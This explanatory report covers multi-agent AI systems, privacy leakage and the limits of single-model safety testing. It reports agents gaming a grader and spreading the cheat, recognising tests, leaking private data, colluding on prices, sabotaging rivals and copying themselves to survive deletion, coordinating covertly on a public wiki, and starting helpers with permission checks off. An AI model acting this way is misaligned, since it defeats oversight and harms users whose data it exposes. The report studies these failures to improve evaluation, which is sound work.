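Most of the models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-5 was the newest defender that Patil and colleagues tested, and all five models in AgentLeak are older. Ogundoyin and Ikram included some newer models and found large differences between models. Private data reached an added agent in 57% to 66% of scenarios with GPT-5-mini but in only 9% to 12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never passed on structured data such as phone numbers and salaries, but it passed on information in ordinary prose, such as internal notes and criminal histories, much more often.

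More reasoning doesn't reliably prevent leaks. *Loose Lips* (2026), which studied agents that hold personal information about their users and talk to other agents, found that reasoning models leaked more than comparable models without reasoning, and that leaks grew as conversations went on. Reasoning about the asker helped a great deal in experiments by Patil and colleagues, but those agents knew which combination of facts to watch for.

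Their defences also track one asker at a time, but several people could divide the questions among themselves. *SwarmLeak* (November 2026) examines whether attackers gain from coordinating. It counts how many of five protected values an agent posts in public, so it measures only outright disclosure and would not count a case like John's.

The broadest recent test, *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined single agents that work across email, documents, calendars and other applications. It gave 936 tasks to 12 combinations of models and agent software. The instructions never asked for private information but made it tempting to include, for example by requesting a briefing that readers could understand on its own. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate, and an agent running on GPT-6 Astra sent the hiring manager details from a confidential background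 check. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Running each task five times raised the share with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points, so a company that runs many copies of an agent should expect more leaks than a single run suggests.

The agents were least likely to leak data that looks sensitive. On average they leaked credit card information in 17% of cases and social security numbers in 29%, but booking details in 77% and personal preferences in 85%. Guo and colleagues did not test whether anyone could combine these facts, but bookings and preferences are the kind of everyday detail that compositional leakage relies on, like the purchases in John's case.

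## Whether AI agents combine what each of them knows

AI agents can fail to mention the one fact their group needs, even when they pass on private details nobody asked for. Groups of people also leave out such facts. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus had small groups of students choose among candidates for student president. Some information about the candidates went to everyone in a group, and some went to only one member. The groups mostly discussed the shared information and neglected the rest, so they often missed the best candidate.

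Psychologists call a task a *hidden profile* when the facts that everyone has favour a wrong option and group members can find the right answer only by combining the facts that each holds alone. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a 2012 meta-analysis of 25 years of these experiments. Groups discussed shared facts much more than private ones, and they were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

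Shared facts are more likely to come up by chance alone. Suppose that each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know will come up 76% of the time, because any of them can raise it, but a fact that only one person knows will come up just 30% of the time. If each person has one such private fact, all four will come up in the same discussion less than 1% of the time. Once someone has mentioned a shared fact, the others can also repeat and confirm it, which they can't do for a fact they have never seen.

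### The three conditions of HiddenBench

HiddenBench, which Li and colleagues first released in 2025, tests AI agents in the same position. Each of its 65 tasks describes a decision with a few options. Every agent in a group receives the shared facts plus private facts that no other agent has, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, against 80.7% for a single agent with all the evidence.

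The researchers measure how often agents choose correctly in three conditions. In the first, each agent has only its own share of the facts and chooses before any discussion. In the second, an agent has all the facts and chooses alone. In the third, each agent starts with its own share, talks with the others for several rounds, and then chooses. If agents do badly with their own share and well with all the facts, a group that still chooses wrongly after talking has failed to combine what its members knew.

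In an invented example, three agents are choosing a café for a team lunch, and every advantage counts equally. All three know that the Harbour has a sea view, good coffee and outdoor tables, and that the Mill has cheap soup. Only the first agent knows that the Mill takes large bookings, only the second that it has a vegetarian menu, and only the third that it is next to the station. Each agent therefore knows of three advantages for the Harbour and two for the Mill, and would choose the Harbour. Together they know of four advantages for the Mill, so the group has distributed knowledge that the Mill is better.

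If the agents begin by stating their preferences, each hears the other two agree with it about the Harbour. This agreement looks like independent support even though all three opinions rest on the same facts. If one agent then mentions the large bookings, the other two see a tie. Every agent will prefer the Mill only after all three have mentioned their private facts.

Li and colleagues produced most of the real tasks by having GPT-4.1 write 200 candidates and testing them on agents running the same model. They kept the 57 that agents solved at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own share. They added five tasks from experiments on people and three that they designed by hand.

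Guessing among three options is right a third of the time, so a score below 20% suggests that the shared facts mislead the agents. A group has to overcome this as well as collect its private facts. Agents may do better in ordinary work, where the facts they share don't necessarily mislead them.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Agents that had only their own facts chose correctly 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. The table shows some results for all three conditions, including results from a small experiment with people.

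| Who chose | Own facts only | After discussion | All the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3 tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, the same 3 tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between the people's score with separate facts and their score with all the facts. For GPT-4.1, it closed about 31%. This comparison is rough because it covers only three tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best of the 15 models after discussion, closed 59% of its gap, while GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

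### Where the facts get lost

A group might fail because its members don't share their private facts, or because they don't use the facts they hear. To find out which, Li and colleagues made every agent reveal everything it knew in its first message. They also tried adding a "secretary" agent that summarised the discussion after each round. In another experiment, they gave the conversation a simple structure in which each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Then each agent summed up the strongest evidence and voted.

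| Correct choices on 18 tasks | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| With a simple structure | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals everything first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The scores for ordinary discussion are oddly low compared with those across the whole benchmark, where GPT-4.1 got about 34% right after discussion and Gemini 2.5 Flash 55%. The conditions must have been harder here or the scoring stricter, and the improvements might be smaller elsewhere. But the bottom row doesn't depend on that comparison. When the agents had one another's facts, they nearly always chose correctly, so they failed mostly because they didn't mention those facts in discussion.

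Asking agents to share what they knew helped less than making them share it. On the three hand-designed tasks, GPT-4.1 groups chose correctly 37% of the time when told that their information might differ, and 47% when instructed to share everything. Longer conversations didn't improve accuracy, which was 23% after 15 rounds and 13% after 20, though with so few tasks the drop may be due to chance. In groups that did better, agents said when a point was new to them and asked what else the others knew, while agents in groups that did worse agreed on an option before the private facts had come up.

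An agent instructed to disagree can interrupt this early agreement. Including one in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

Larger groups did worse on the whole. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. The trend is uncertain, because the researchers tested each size above four on only five tasks, and groups of six did better than groups of five. It does fit the earlier arithmetic. If seven members each have a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact they all share will come up 92% of the time. If each also holds one private fact, all seven of those will come up in about one discussion in 4,600.

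### Exchanging data without finishing the calculation

Agents do not always manage to use what they collect. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent part of a data set, such as a list of numbers, and asked the group for something that depended on the whole set, such as the largest number. The instructions explained the task and how to reach the other agents, so no agent had to guess that another might hold a useful fact.

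Some of the 30 tasks need little communication. To find the largest number, each agent can pick the largest in its own part and send it to a single collector. A running total requires each agent to get a result from its neighbour, and sorting may require any agent to get data from any other. The researchers ran every task with three models, six group sizes from 2 to 100 agents, and three ways of communicating (direct messages, broadcasts and shared files), for a total of 1,620 experiments.

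DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 36.9% of them, GPT-OSS-120B in 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B in 8.2%. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 61% in groups of two to 18% in groups of 100. Of the three arrangements, shared files were the most like a common store, but no model did best with them.

The agents exchanged plenty of messages and often organised themselves sensibly. When they looked for the largest number, for instance, they sent their results to one agent without anyone telling them to. But one group of 100 agents submitted 12 different answers to the same problem.

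Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often gather enough information but cannot integrate it. Their breakdown of about 300 runs only partly supports this. In 29% of the runs, agents had received all the data and still calculated the wrong answer, sometimes by one. But in 37%, agents answered before they had heard from enough of the others, in one case after contacting 28 of 100 agents. Answering too early resembles the early agreement in HiddenBench more than a failure to integrate information.

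The scoring is also strict, because a run succeeds only if every agent submits the right answer. On the simplest tasks, an average of 88% of DeepSeek's agents gave a right or nearly right answer, but only 62% of runs succeeded. This standard makes sense for an engineer who needs a hundred machines to agree, but it understates what a fleet can find out. Whoever runs the fleet needs only one agent to have the information, provided they know which agent to trust.

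Some of the failures in large groups also came from the amount of data, which grew with the group. On the simplest tasks, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent that had all the data succeeded 97% of the time with the amount meant for two agents and 20% of the time with the amount meant for 100. Splitting the data among agents lowered those rates to 82% and 10%.

### Managing the conversation

Babu and colleagues tried to fix discussions on HiddenBench by adding a manager, a program that directs the conversation without answering the question or supplying facts. After each message, every agent reports how likely it rates each option. The manager uses these reports and the conversation so far to estimate how divided the group is, whether the last message added evidence, and whether the agents' confidence is rising without good reason.

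The manager then makes one of four requests. It can ask the agent whose view differs most from the group's to challenge the leading option or explain a disagreement. It can also ask the agent that has spoken least to give a new piece of evidence or join the discussion, since that agent is the most likely to have facts it hasn't mentioned.

Across 12 models, groups with a manager that followed fixed rules chose correctly 83% of the time on average, compared with 26% for groups whose agents simply took turns. Groups whose manager used a language model or a small neural network did slightly worse, at 80% and 77%. Removing the request that brought in quiet agents lowered accuracy more than removing any of the other three.

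Managed groups also chose correctly more often than single agents that had all the facts, by an average of 13 percentage points. Most of this lead comes from weaker models that do poorly when given many facts at once. Qwen3-4B chose correctly 37% of the time when it had all the facts and chose alone, and 73% in a group with the rule-following manager. For the five models that scored at least 87% alone with all the facts, groups with the same manager scored only about 4 points higher.

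Even that small lead may not be real. Every score that Babu and colleagues report for managed groups on HiddenBench is a multiple of 1/45, whereas the scores for unmanaged groups are consistent with three runs of all 65 tasks. The managed groups therefore seem to have been tested on only part of the benchmark, perhaps 15 tasks three times each. A different selection of tasks could easily explain the 4-point lead, though it is unlikely to explain the gap between 26% and 83%.

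The managed groups also used more computing power, because the system checks a request by trying the alternatives in separate copies of the conversation and keeping only one. Babu and colleagues prove a statistical limit on how far a request is likely to fall short of the best alternative. This limit uses the system's own measure of how well the discussion is going, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

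Managing the conversation closes nearly all of the gap on HiddenBench. The method suits the test well because each agent holds only a little private information, and asking for something new will probably bring it out. An agent with ten thousand customer records would find it much harder to tell which ones the others need.

Better models had not removed the problem by mid-2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the newest model in the main comparison, chose correctly 95% of the time when it had all the facts, but groups of its agents that took turns chose correctly only 43% of the time. With the rule-following manager, the groups got every task right.

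### Teams that succeed

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which had taken mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. In 11 days, dozens of agents working together under one researcher wrote 13 million lines in a language that lets a computer check every step, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way.

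Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) explains how the agents coordinated. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The researchers then moved them to a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and any other could look up which parts were ready to prove. In a later experiment, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. One agent led the other 999, and they used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work.

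This remarkable coordination shows division of labour much more than pooled observation. In the later experiment, the agents had the same list of 60 statements to prove, the same library of mathematics and the same 47 results from the earlier proof. No agent had seen anything the others could not have seen. One agent working at the same rate would have needed more than three years to do the work of 1,000 agents, but it would not have needed any other information.

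The agents used theorems that others had proved, but those theorems followed from material that every agent already had. The arrangement also removed the main difficulty of a hidden profile, because no agent had to guess what the others needed or whether to believe them. The platform in the first project listed what was missing, and in both projects a computer checked each proof. This fits a remark in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that agents cooperate well when they can treat one another as tools, and struggle when they are long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

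Agents can also gain from sharing discoveries as they work. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared folder and no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that requires agents to solve unfamiliar problems, a team that communicated solved as many tasks as a group four times its size whose agents worked separately. In another test, agents tried to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits. Four communicating agents got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate agents and 2,461 for the best earlier solution.

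This comes closer to pooling, because when one agent tries something, the others learn the result without trying it themselves. Another agent could usually have made the same attempt, though, so much of the benefit is saved effort. Park and colleagues found that separate agents may do better when computing power is short or when there is no clear measure of progress. An agent that has just made a program smaller can tell that it has found something worth sharing, while an agent in HiddenBench that knows one fact about a bridge has no similar way to tell whether that fact matters.

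In mid-2026, agents shared answers on a large scale without being asked. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reported on 4 September that OpenAI agents had turned a German website into a bulletin board for other agents. According to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026), four researchers found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, mostly on one little-used public wiki. The agents first posted there on 24 May and began exchanging answers to their web research tasks in large numbers on 16 June. They made about 13,000 edits over the following week, and a last flurry came on 1 and 2 July, according to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents sometimes used answers posted by others that had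 received the same question earlier. The researchers saw only what the agents had left in public, and could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system fails to follow human intentions, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from the company.

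### When pooling happens

The agents on the wiki spontaneously shared what they knew, which agents in HiddenBench mostly failed to do even when put in a conversation together. One likely reason is that the wiki agents could recognise what was useful. When an agent had just answered a question, any other agent with the same question would want the answer. Sharing answers mostly saved time, since another agent could have repeated the research. The agents also exchanged information about the timing of later rounds, and this looks more like genuine pooling because an agent that had not yet reached those rounds may have had no other way to learn it.

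Agents don't need to recognise what is useful if the system makes them report it anyway. A phone lying still sends Google's server a signal when it detects shaking that may be an earthquake, and the server works out whether it is one. The agents that had to reveal all their facts at the start did nearly as well as a single agent that had them all. The low scores for open discussion therefore show what agents tend to do when left to talk, but give little evidence of what someone could learn from the same agents' records. A company that stores every agent's files and messages can skip the discussion and give them all to one agent, as in the HiddenBench condition where a single agent has all the facts.

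This works best when the collection is small. HiddenBench tasks have about a dozen facts each, and on SILO-BENCH even a single agent with all the data usually failed once the dataset was large enough. The company could use an ordinary program instead for sums and sorting, but not so easily for scattered remarks in a million customer conversations, where someone has to judge what each remark means before combining it with others.

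HiddenBench and SILO-BENCH also gave the agents a question to answer. The agents knew they had to choose a place or find a number, so the experiments tested only whether they would combine the right facts. In a company's records, nobody may have thought to ask whether John has a heart problem. The experiments did not measure how often agents would notice, without being asked a question, that their separate facts together implied something.

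## What safety tests of a single model cover and miss

Before releasing a model, an AI company usually tests what it can do and how it behaves, and publishes the results in a report called a *system card*. One example is the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 together with Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations that need looser limits for legitimate work can apply to use Mythos.

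### How Anthropic and METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card section by section, mainly covering biological threats, the automation of AI research, cyberattacks, harmful requests, agent safety, and alignment.

One of the biology exercises tested people working with the model. Teams wrote reports on assigned scenarios, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model did not reach the higher of the company's two danger thresholds for biology, but he doubted that such exercises would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

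METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, tested how much Mythos 5.2 could contribute to AI research and development (METR, 2026). It ran a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It also had questionnaire answers and an interview with a researcher. METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. METR's agreement with Anthropic was for an assessment of AI research, so METR had no reason to test whether the model could identify or track people.

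Four days before the release, METR published a separate assessment, based on much more internal information, of how much AI speeds up research across Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3. This comes closer to measuring a fleet because it covers the work of a whole company and its models. But it measures how fast they work, not whether they could learn something new by combining their data.

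Anthropic also ran an automated audit, which looks for bad behaviour in transcripts of the model's actions in test situations. In 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, signs inside the model suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little idea of how this changed the model's behaviour. Tests of groups have the same problem, since agents working together can also recognise a test.

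Some of Anthropic's tests involve several agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the previous version, has about five pages on these tests, including a programming benchmark that agents attempt as a team. The pages are in the chapter on capabilities, next to benchmarks for office work and mathematics, not in the chapters on dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz's review of the newer card has a heading called "The Anti-Swarm" among the alignment tests, which suggests that Anthropic also examined group behaviour when testing alignment.

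No heading in the contents list of the Mythos 5.1 card mentions re-identification, location tracking or surveillance. That is weak evidence that Anthropic didn't test them, because a topic can appear without its own heading. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 listed "tracking and surveillance" among the subjects of its longer test conversations, in which Anthropic scores how a model handles harmful requests. Opus 5.5 did worse on this subject than Opus 5.

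A test like this measures whether a model helps someone it shouldn't, not how well it could track a person if it tried. A model that refuses may still be able to track someone, as the agents in the study by Lermen and colleagues showed.

### Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents

In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments on groups of Claude agents. The researchers were concerned that harmless quirks in individual agents might add up to harmful results when many agents interact. *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives a detailed account.

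In one experiment, three agents running the same model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. Only one version could be used, and none of the agents knew about the others at first. When their work kept disappearing, all three assumed sabotage. They shut down one another's programs, wrote scripts that copied themselves to survive deletion, and locked one another out of the system. Mythos 5 agents eventually made peace in 98% of 120 runs, often apologising and asking for a human to step in, but they were quicker than weaker models to lock out their rivals.

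Agents also tended to make the same choices. Of 30 agents that started work on a game together, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. When agents had to compete for access to a shared service, they all decided to request a turn 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the service accepted 117. The plan might have worked for a single agent, so testing one agent would not have revealed the jam.

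In one experiment, three to eight agents sold the same goods at the same cost, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on a minimum price by the third round. When the researchers cut off all direct communication, the agents matched one another's public prices instead.

Groups did badly at a task that required close cooperation. Eighty agents spent 12 hours building a text adventure game, and the results were close to unplayable whether the agents chose their own teams, had fixed roles or had a chief executive. Agents running two of the older models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were merged because they conflicted. Agents running two newer models avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 both shared a lot of code and merged most of their changes.

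They did much better at finding security flaws, a task that is easy to divide up. A group of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws in 15 open-source projects, using about 27 million tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write). Agents working separately found 21 with about 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but the separate agents were told to search only certain parts of the code, and Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient. The group missed nine of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, despite using far more tokens.

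All of these experiments show that a group can behave differently from its members, but in most of them the agents didn't depend on one another's observations. Two other experiments measured pooling. In the first, an agent that could see nothing had to make 10 to 15 decisions about a route using overlapping reports from four scouts, each describing part of the scene. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. When that scout lied often, agents running Sonnet models chose correctly as little as 62% of the time, while Mythos 5 stayed at about 85%. The overlap between reports made Mythos 5's accuracy possible, because a lie about something only one scout had seen would have been much harder to catch.

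The second was a hidden profile task, like those in HiddenBench. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. Groups of four that talked and then voted were right 17% to 36% of the time with most models, but about 85% of the time with Mythos 5. Each model had 400 runs, so chance can't explain a gap this large. By June 2026, instances of at least one model could pool facts in open discussion and do nearly as well as a single agent with all the facts, without a manager or a rule that everyone must reveal everything.

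The researchers chose the facts and asked the question, as in HiddenBench, so neither experiment tested what a fleet could learn about a real person from the records it already holds.

Google DeepMind has also studied groups, setting 100 Gemini agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to trick the program that graded the answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that the trick spread through the group in 27 minutes. The agents had been told not to cheat, but 14% did, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

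### Why small computing budgets cause a similar error

Single-model tests can also understate what a model can do if they limit how much computing power it may use. *More compute, more capability*, a study of these limits by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that about 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only by agents with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. In one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens.

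Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimated the length of task that the best current models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones, and the best models' progress over the past year looked about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

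A test score will be too low if the tester gives the model too few tokens or too few observations, but a larger token budget fixes only the first problem. In the earlier town example, an instance that knows only about the cycling has a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing the right person, however long it thinks. If it also learned about the hospital and the coffee, it could pick at random among the residents who fit all three facts and be right about 79% of the time.

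AISI's remedy could make the second error harder to notice. The institute now tests models at several token budgets and checks whether performance has stopped rising, since a score that is still rising is only a lower bound. This is a sensible way to find out whether an agent has had enough tokens. But if an agent lacks a fact that only another instance holds, its score will level off early and stay level, and the tester may mistake the missing information for a limit of the model's ability.

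AISI found one benchmark, a set of medical tasks called HealthBench, where scores levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help little when an agent gets weak feedback on its work. Scores can level off for several reasons, so someone has to examine the task to find out which one applies.

Both errors may grow as models improve. AISI found that newer models make better use of extra tokens, and Mythos 5 made much better use of its partners' facts than other models did. The evidence for the second trend is much weaker because it comes from one model on one kind of task.

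### Four ways to miss a pooled capability

The simplest test is to give the model only what one instance would know. On HiddenBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually chose wrongly when given one agent's facts but almost always chose correctly when given every agent's. A tester who saw only the first result would badly underestimate what the model could do for someone with access to all the agents' records. This problem matters less for a test like METR's speedrun, because an agent can find out whether a change makes training faster by trying it.

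Testers can also miss a capability by running every instance separately. They may run a hundred copies and report how many succeed, but no copy can use what another has found. If Google DeepMind had tested its agents this way, very few might have used the trick that one of them discovered, and cheating would have looked rare. In a connected group, that single discovery was enough to make cheating common.

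In Anthropic's audit, a judge scores each transcript separately. This works well for finding lies or sabotage, which usually show up in one transcript, but it can miss compositional leakage, which is spread across several. When Patil and colleagues' agents gave away John's apparent heart problem, each answer looked harmless on its own.

Instances may share stores of information that didn't exist during testing. METR's observations of Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, when no customer had yet accumulated its logs and saved memories. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how a shared message board made a group of agents more capable by letting them use security exploits that others had posted. Such a store can also appear unplanned, as when OpenAI's agents began posting answers on a public wiki.

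A test can have more than one of these flaws, and fixing one may not fix the others. Suppose a tester lets ten agents talk to one another but gives them all the same public documents. The agents can share what they have read, but they have all read the same things. If the tester then gives each agent different private records but scores only their individual answers, the test will still miss a fact that can be inferred only by combining three of those answers.

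### Why evaluators still test one model at a time

One good reason to test single models is that the results are easy to compare. METR ran the same speedrun on Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within a few months, which helps it judge how far each model has advanced. A group's results depend on much more than the model. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's tests, the framework that connected the agents greatly affected how often the same model leaked private data. If two companies tested their models in different frameworks, nobody could tell whether a difference in scores came from the models.

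Berkeley researchers examined more than 1,600 records of agents working in seven widely used frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. According to 新智元, the great majority came from poorly designed roles, communication and checks, not from a model turning bad. A company that sells a model to thousands of customers doesn't know how each will connect its agents, so it can't test every arrangement in advance.

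Evaluators are also short of time. METR had Opus 5.5 for ten business days and ran five tasks. In June, it tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't find the upper limit of what the model could do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning by November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. If METR can't yet tell how capable one instance is, it can reasonably work on that before testing groups.

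The price of computing power is a weaker argument against testing groups of AI instances than it seems. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, so the 27 million tokens in Anthropic's search for security flaws would cost between $216 and $1,080. Running 78 cybersecurity tasks once each with a single agent, at AISI's larger budget of 50 million tokens per task, could cost between $31,000 and $156,000. For a group test, building a realistic collection of records and deciding what counts as a discovery would probably cost more than the computing.

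Single-model tests also catch many of the dangers that people associate with fleets, such as the dossiers that Paleka and colleagues' agent compiled and most of the speech leak in Gyrophone. When one instance can do the harm alone, testing that instance is the quickest way to find out.

Tests that include helper agents cover some of what tests of a model working alone miss, because they can show whether the model delegates well and safely. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model started helpers with their permission checks switched off. But helpers mostly divide labour instead of pooling observations, so a high score with ten helpers is weak evidence of what ten agents could learn if each had seen something the others had not.

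## What testing a whole fleet would require

A *fleet-level evaluation* tests a group of instances together with the data they can combine. Researchers have proposed ways to monitor groups of agents, calculate what different groupings can do, and test agents that belong to different companies. Most of this work concerns skills and coordination, so it needs some adapting to cover pooled observations.

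### Google DeepMind's monitored markets

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of narrower agents that delegate work to one another. They call this *patchwork AGI*. In their example, one agent asks a second to find market news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them. The first agent then writes a financial report that none of the four could have produced alone. Most safety research, however, assumes that AGI will arrive as a single system that its developer can test.

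Such a network might have no clear moment of arrival, so Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest signs to watch for. Overseers would track the hardest tasks that any group of agents can complete and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They would also map which agents communicate, looking for stable clusters with heavy traffic, or "intelligence cores".

The agents would trade services in a controlled market to make this monitoring possible. Each would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner and a tamper-proof log of its actions. Its registered role would determine which databases it could read. Firewalls could stop an agent that runs code from directly calling one that reads data, and circuit breakers would slow or halt trading if activity jumped. A related paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), suggests that agents for high-risk sectors may first need testing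 in a market sealed off from the human economy.

Tomašev and colleagues ran no experiments, and they say many of their measures still need development. They also note that a market is useful only if it affects the outside world, and that every channel to the outside is a possible leak. Agents may learn to stay just below any fixed alarm threshold, so overseers would have to hide the thresholds and keep changing them. Powerful interests, or the agents themselves, might take over the market's controls. Part of the case for patchwork AGI has weakened since 2025, when most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. AISI's more recent estimate for the best models was about 14 hours on cybersecurity tasks, so one agent can now do more of what once seemed to need a group.

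A map of traffic between agents would be a poor way to detect pooled observations. Two agents can combine a decisive pair of facts in one short message, and in John's case the agents exchanged no messages. The firewalls are more relevant because they limit which data can be combined.

Some evidence suggests that large numbers of agents don't pool information by themselves. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social network with over two million AI agents, by posting tasks from accounts that looked like ordinary agents. The researchers posted 103 simple maths problems, with the necessary facts in separate comments. Other agents ignored 93 of the problems. Under the remaining ten, 12 comments attempted a solution and 11 were right. The researchers also posted 2,158 very hard exam questions, and correct answers appeared under 0.19% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6,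 a model that powers many of these agents, got 15.7% right on its own.

The agents on Moltbook had no particular reason to answer, and a fleet whose owner gave it the same problems would probably do much better. All the facts were in one public thread, where a single agent could read them. The experiment therefore measured whether agents would bother to combine facts. It also showed that outsiders can test this on a live population with harmless questions.

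### Coalitional skill games

In a talk, Bullard (2025), in *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, presented a way to calculate what different groupings of agents can do. In a *coalitional skill game*, each agent has some skills and each task requires some. A group can do a task if its members have all the required skills between them. The group's value is

v(C) = the sum of the rewards for every task that group C can do

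and one can subtract a safety cost for risky combinations. Bullard, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, uses the game to look for the best way to divide agents into teams. In her example, which has three tasks, agents working separately can do only one of them.

The game also works for pooled observations if private facts replace skills. In the earlier café example, three agents each know one private advantage of the Mill. If recognising the better café earns a reward of 1, each agent alone has a value of 0 because it prefers the Harbour. Any pair also has a value of 0, because with two private facts the cafés are tied. All three together have a value of 1. A tester who tried only single agents and pairs, as Ogundoyin and Ikram did, would miss this capability.

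Testing every possible group soon becomes impractical, since ten agents can form 1,023 groups and twenty can form more than a million. In the game, adding a member never takes away a skill, so if the whole fleet can't do a task, no part of it can. A tester can therefore start with everyone and remove agents to find the smallest group that still succeeds. Real agents don't follow this rule. On HiddenBench, larger groups mostly did worse even though they had all the facts. The game therefore describes a fleet's distributed knowledge better than its behaviour, and someone still has to list the tasks and the facts each one needs. Bullard's talk contained no measurements.

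### The pattern that no single organisation sees

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, examines who could act on problems like these. It distinguishes agents that all belong to one organisation, agents from several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. An organisation can inspect and stop its own agents, but it loses much of this control once they interact with other people's agents.

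Reid and colleagues describe a *population-scale monitoring gap*, in which each organisation sees everything its own agents do but not the pattern across organisations. They warn that many small privacy leaks may add up in ways that no single organisation can detect. If the three agents in John's case belonged to three companies, each company would find one harmless answer in its logs.

Reid and colleagues propose several remedies, including shared incident reports, monitoring that combines data from all participants, and a common sandbox where organisations test their agents together. A company that can't get its partners' agents into a sandbox can simulate plausible ones, though they acknowledge this is less realistic.

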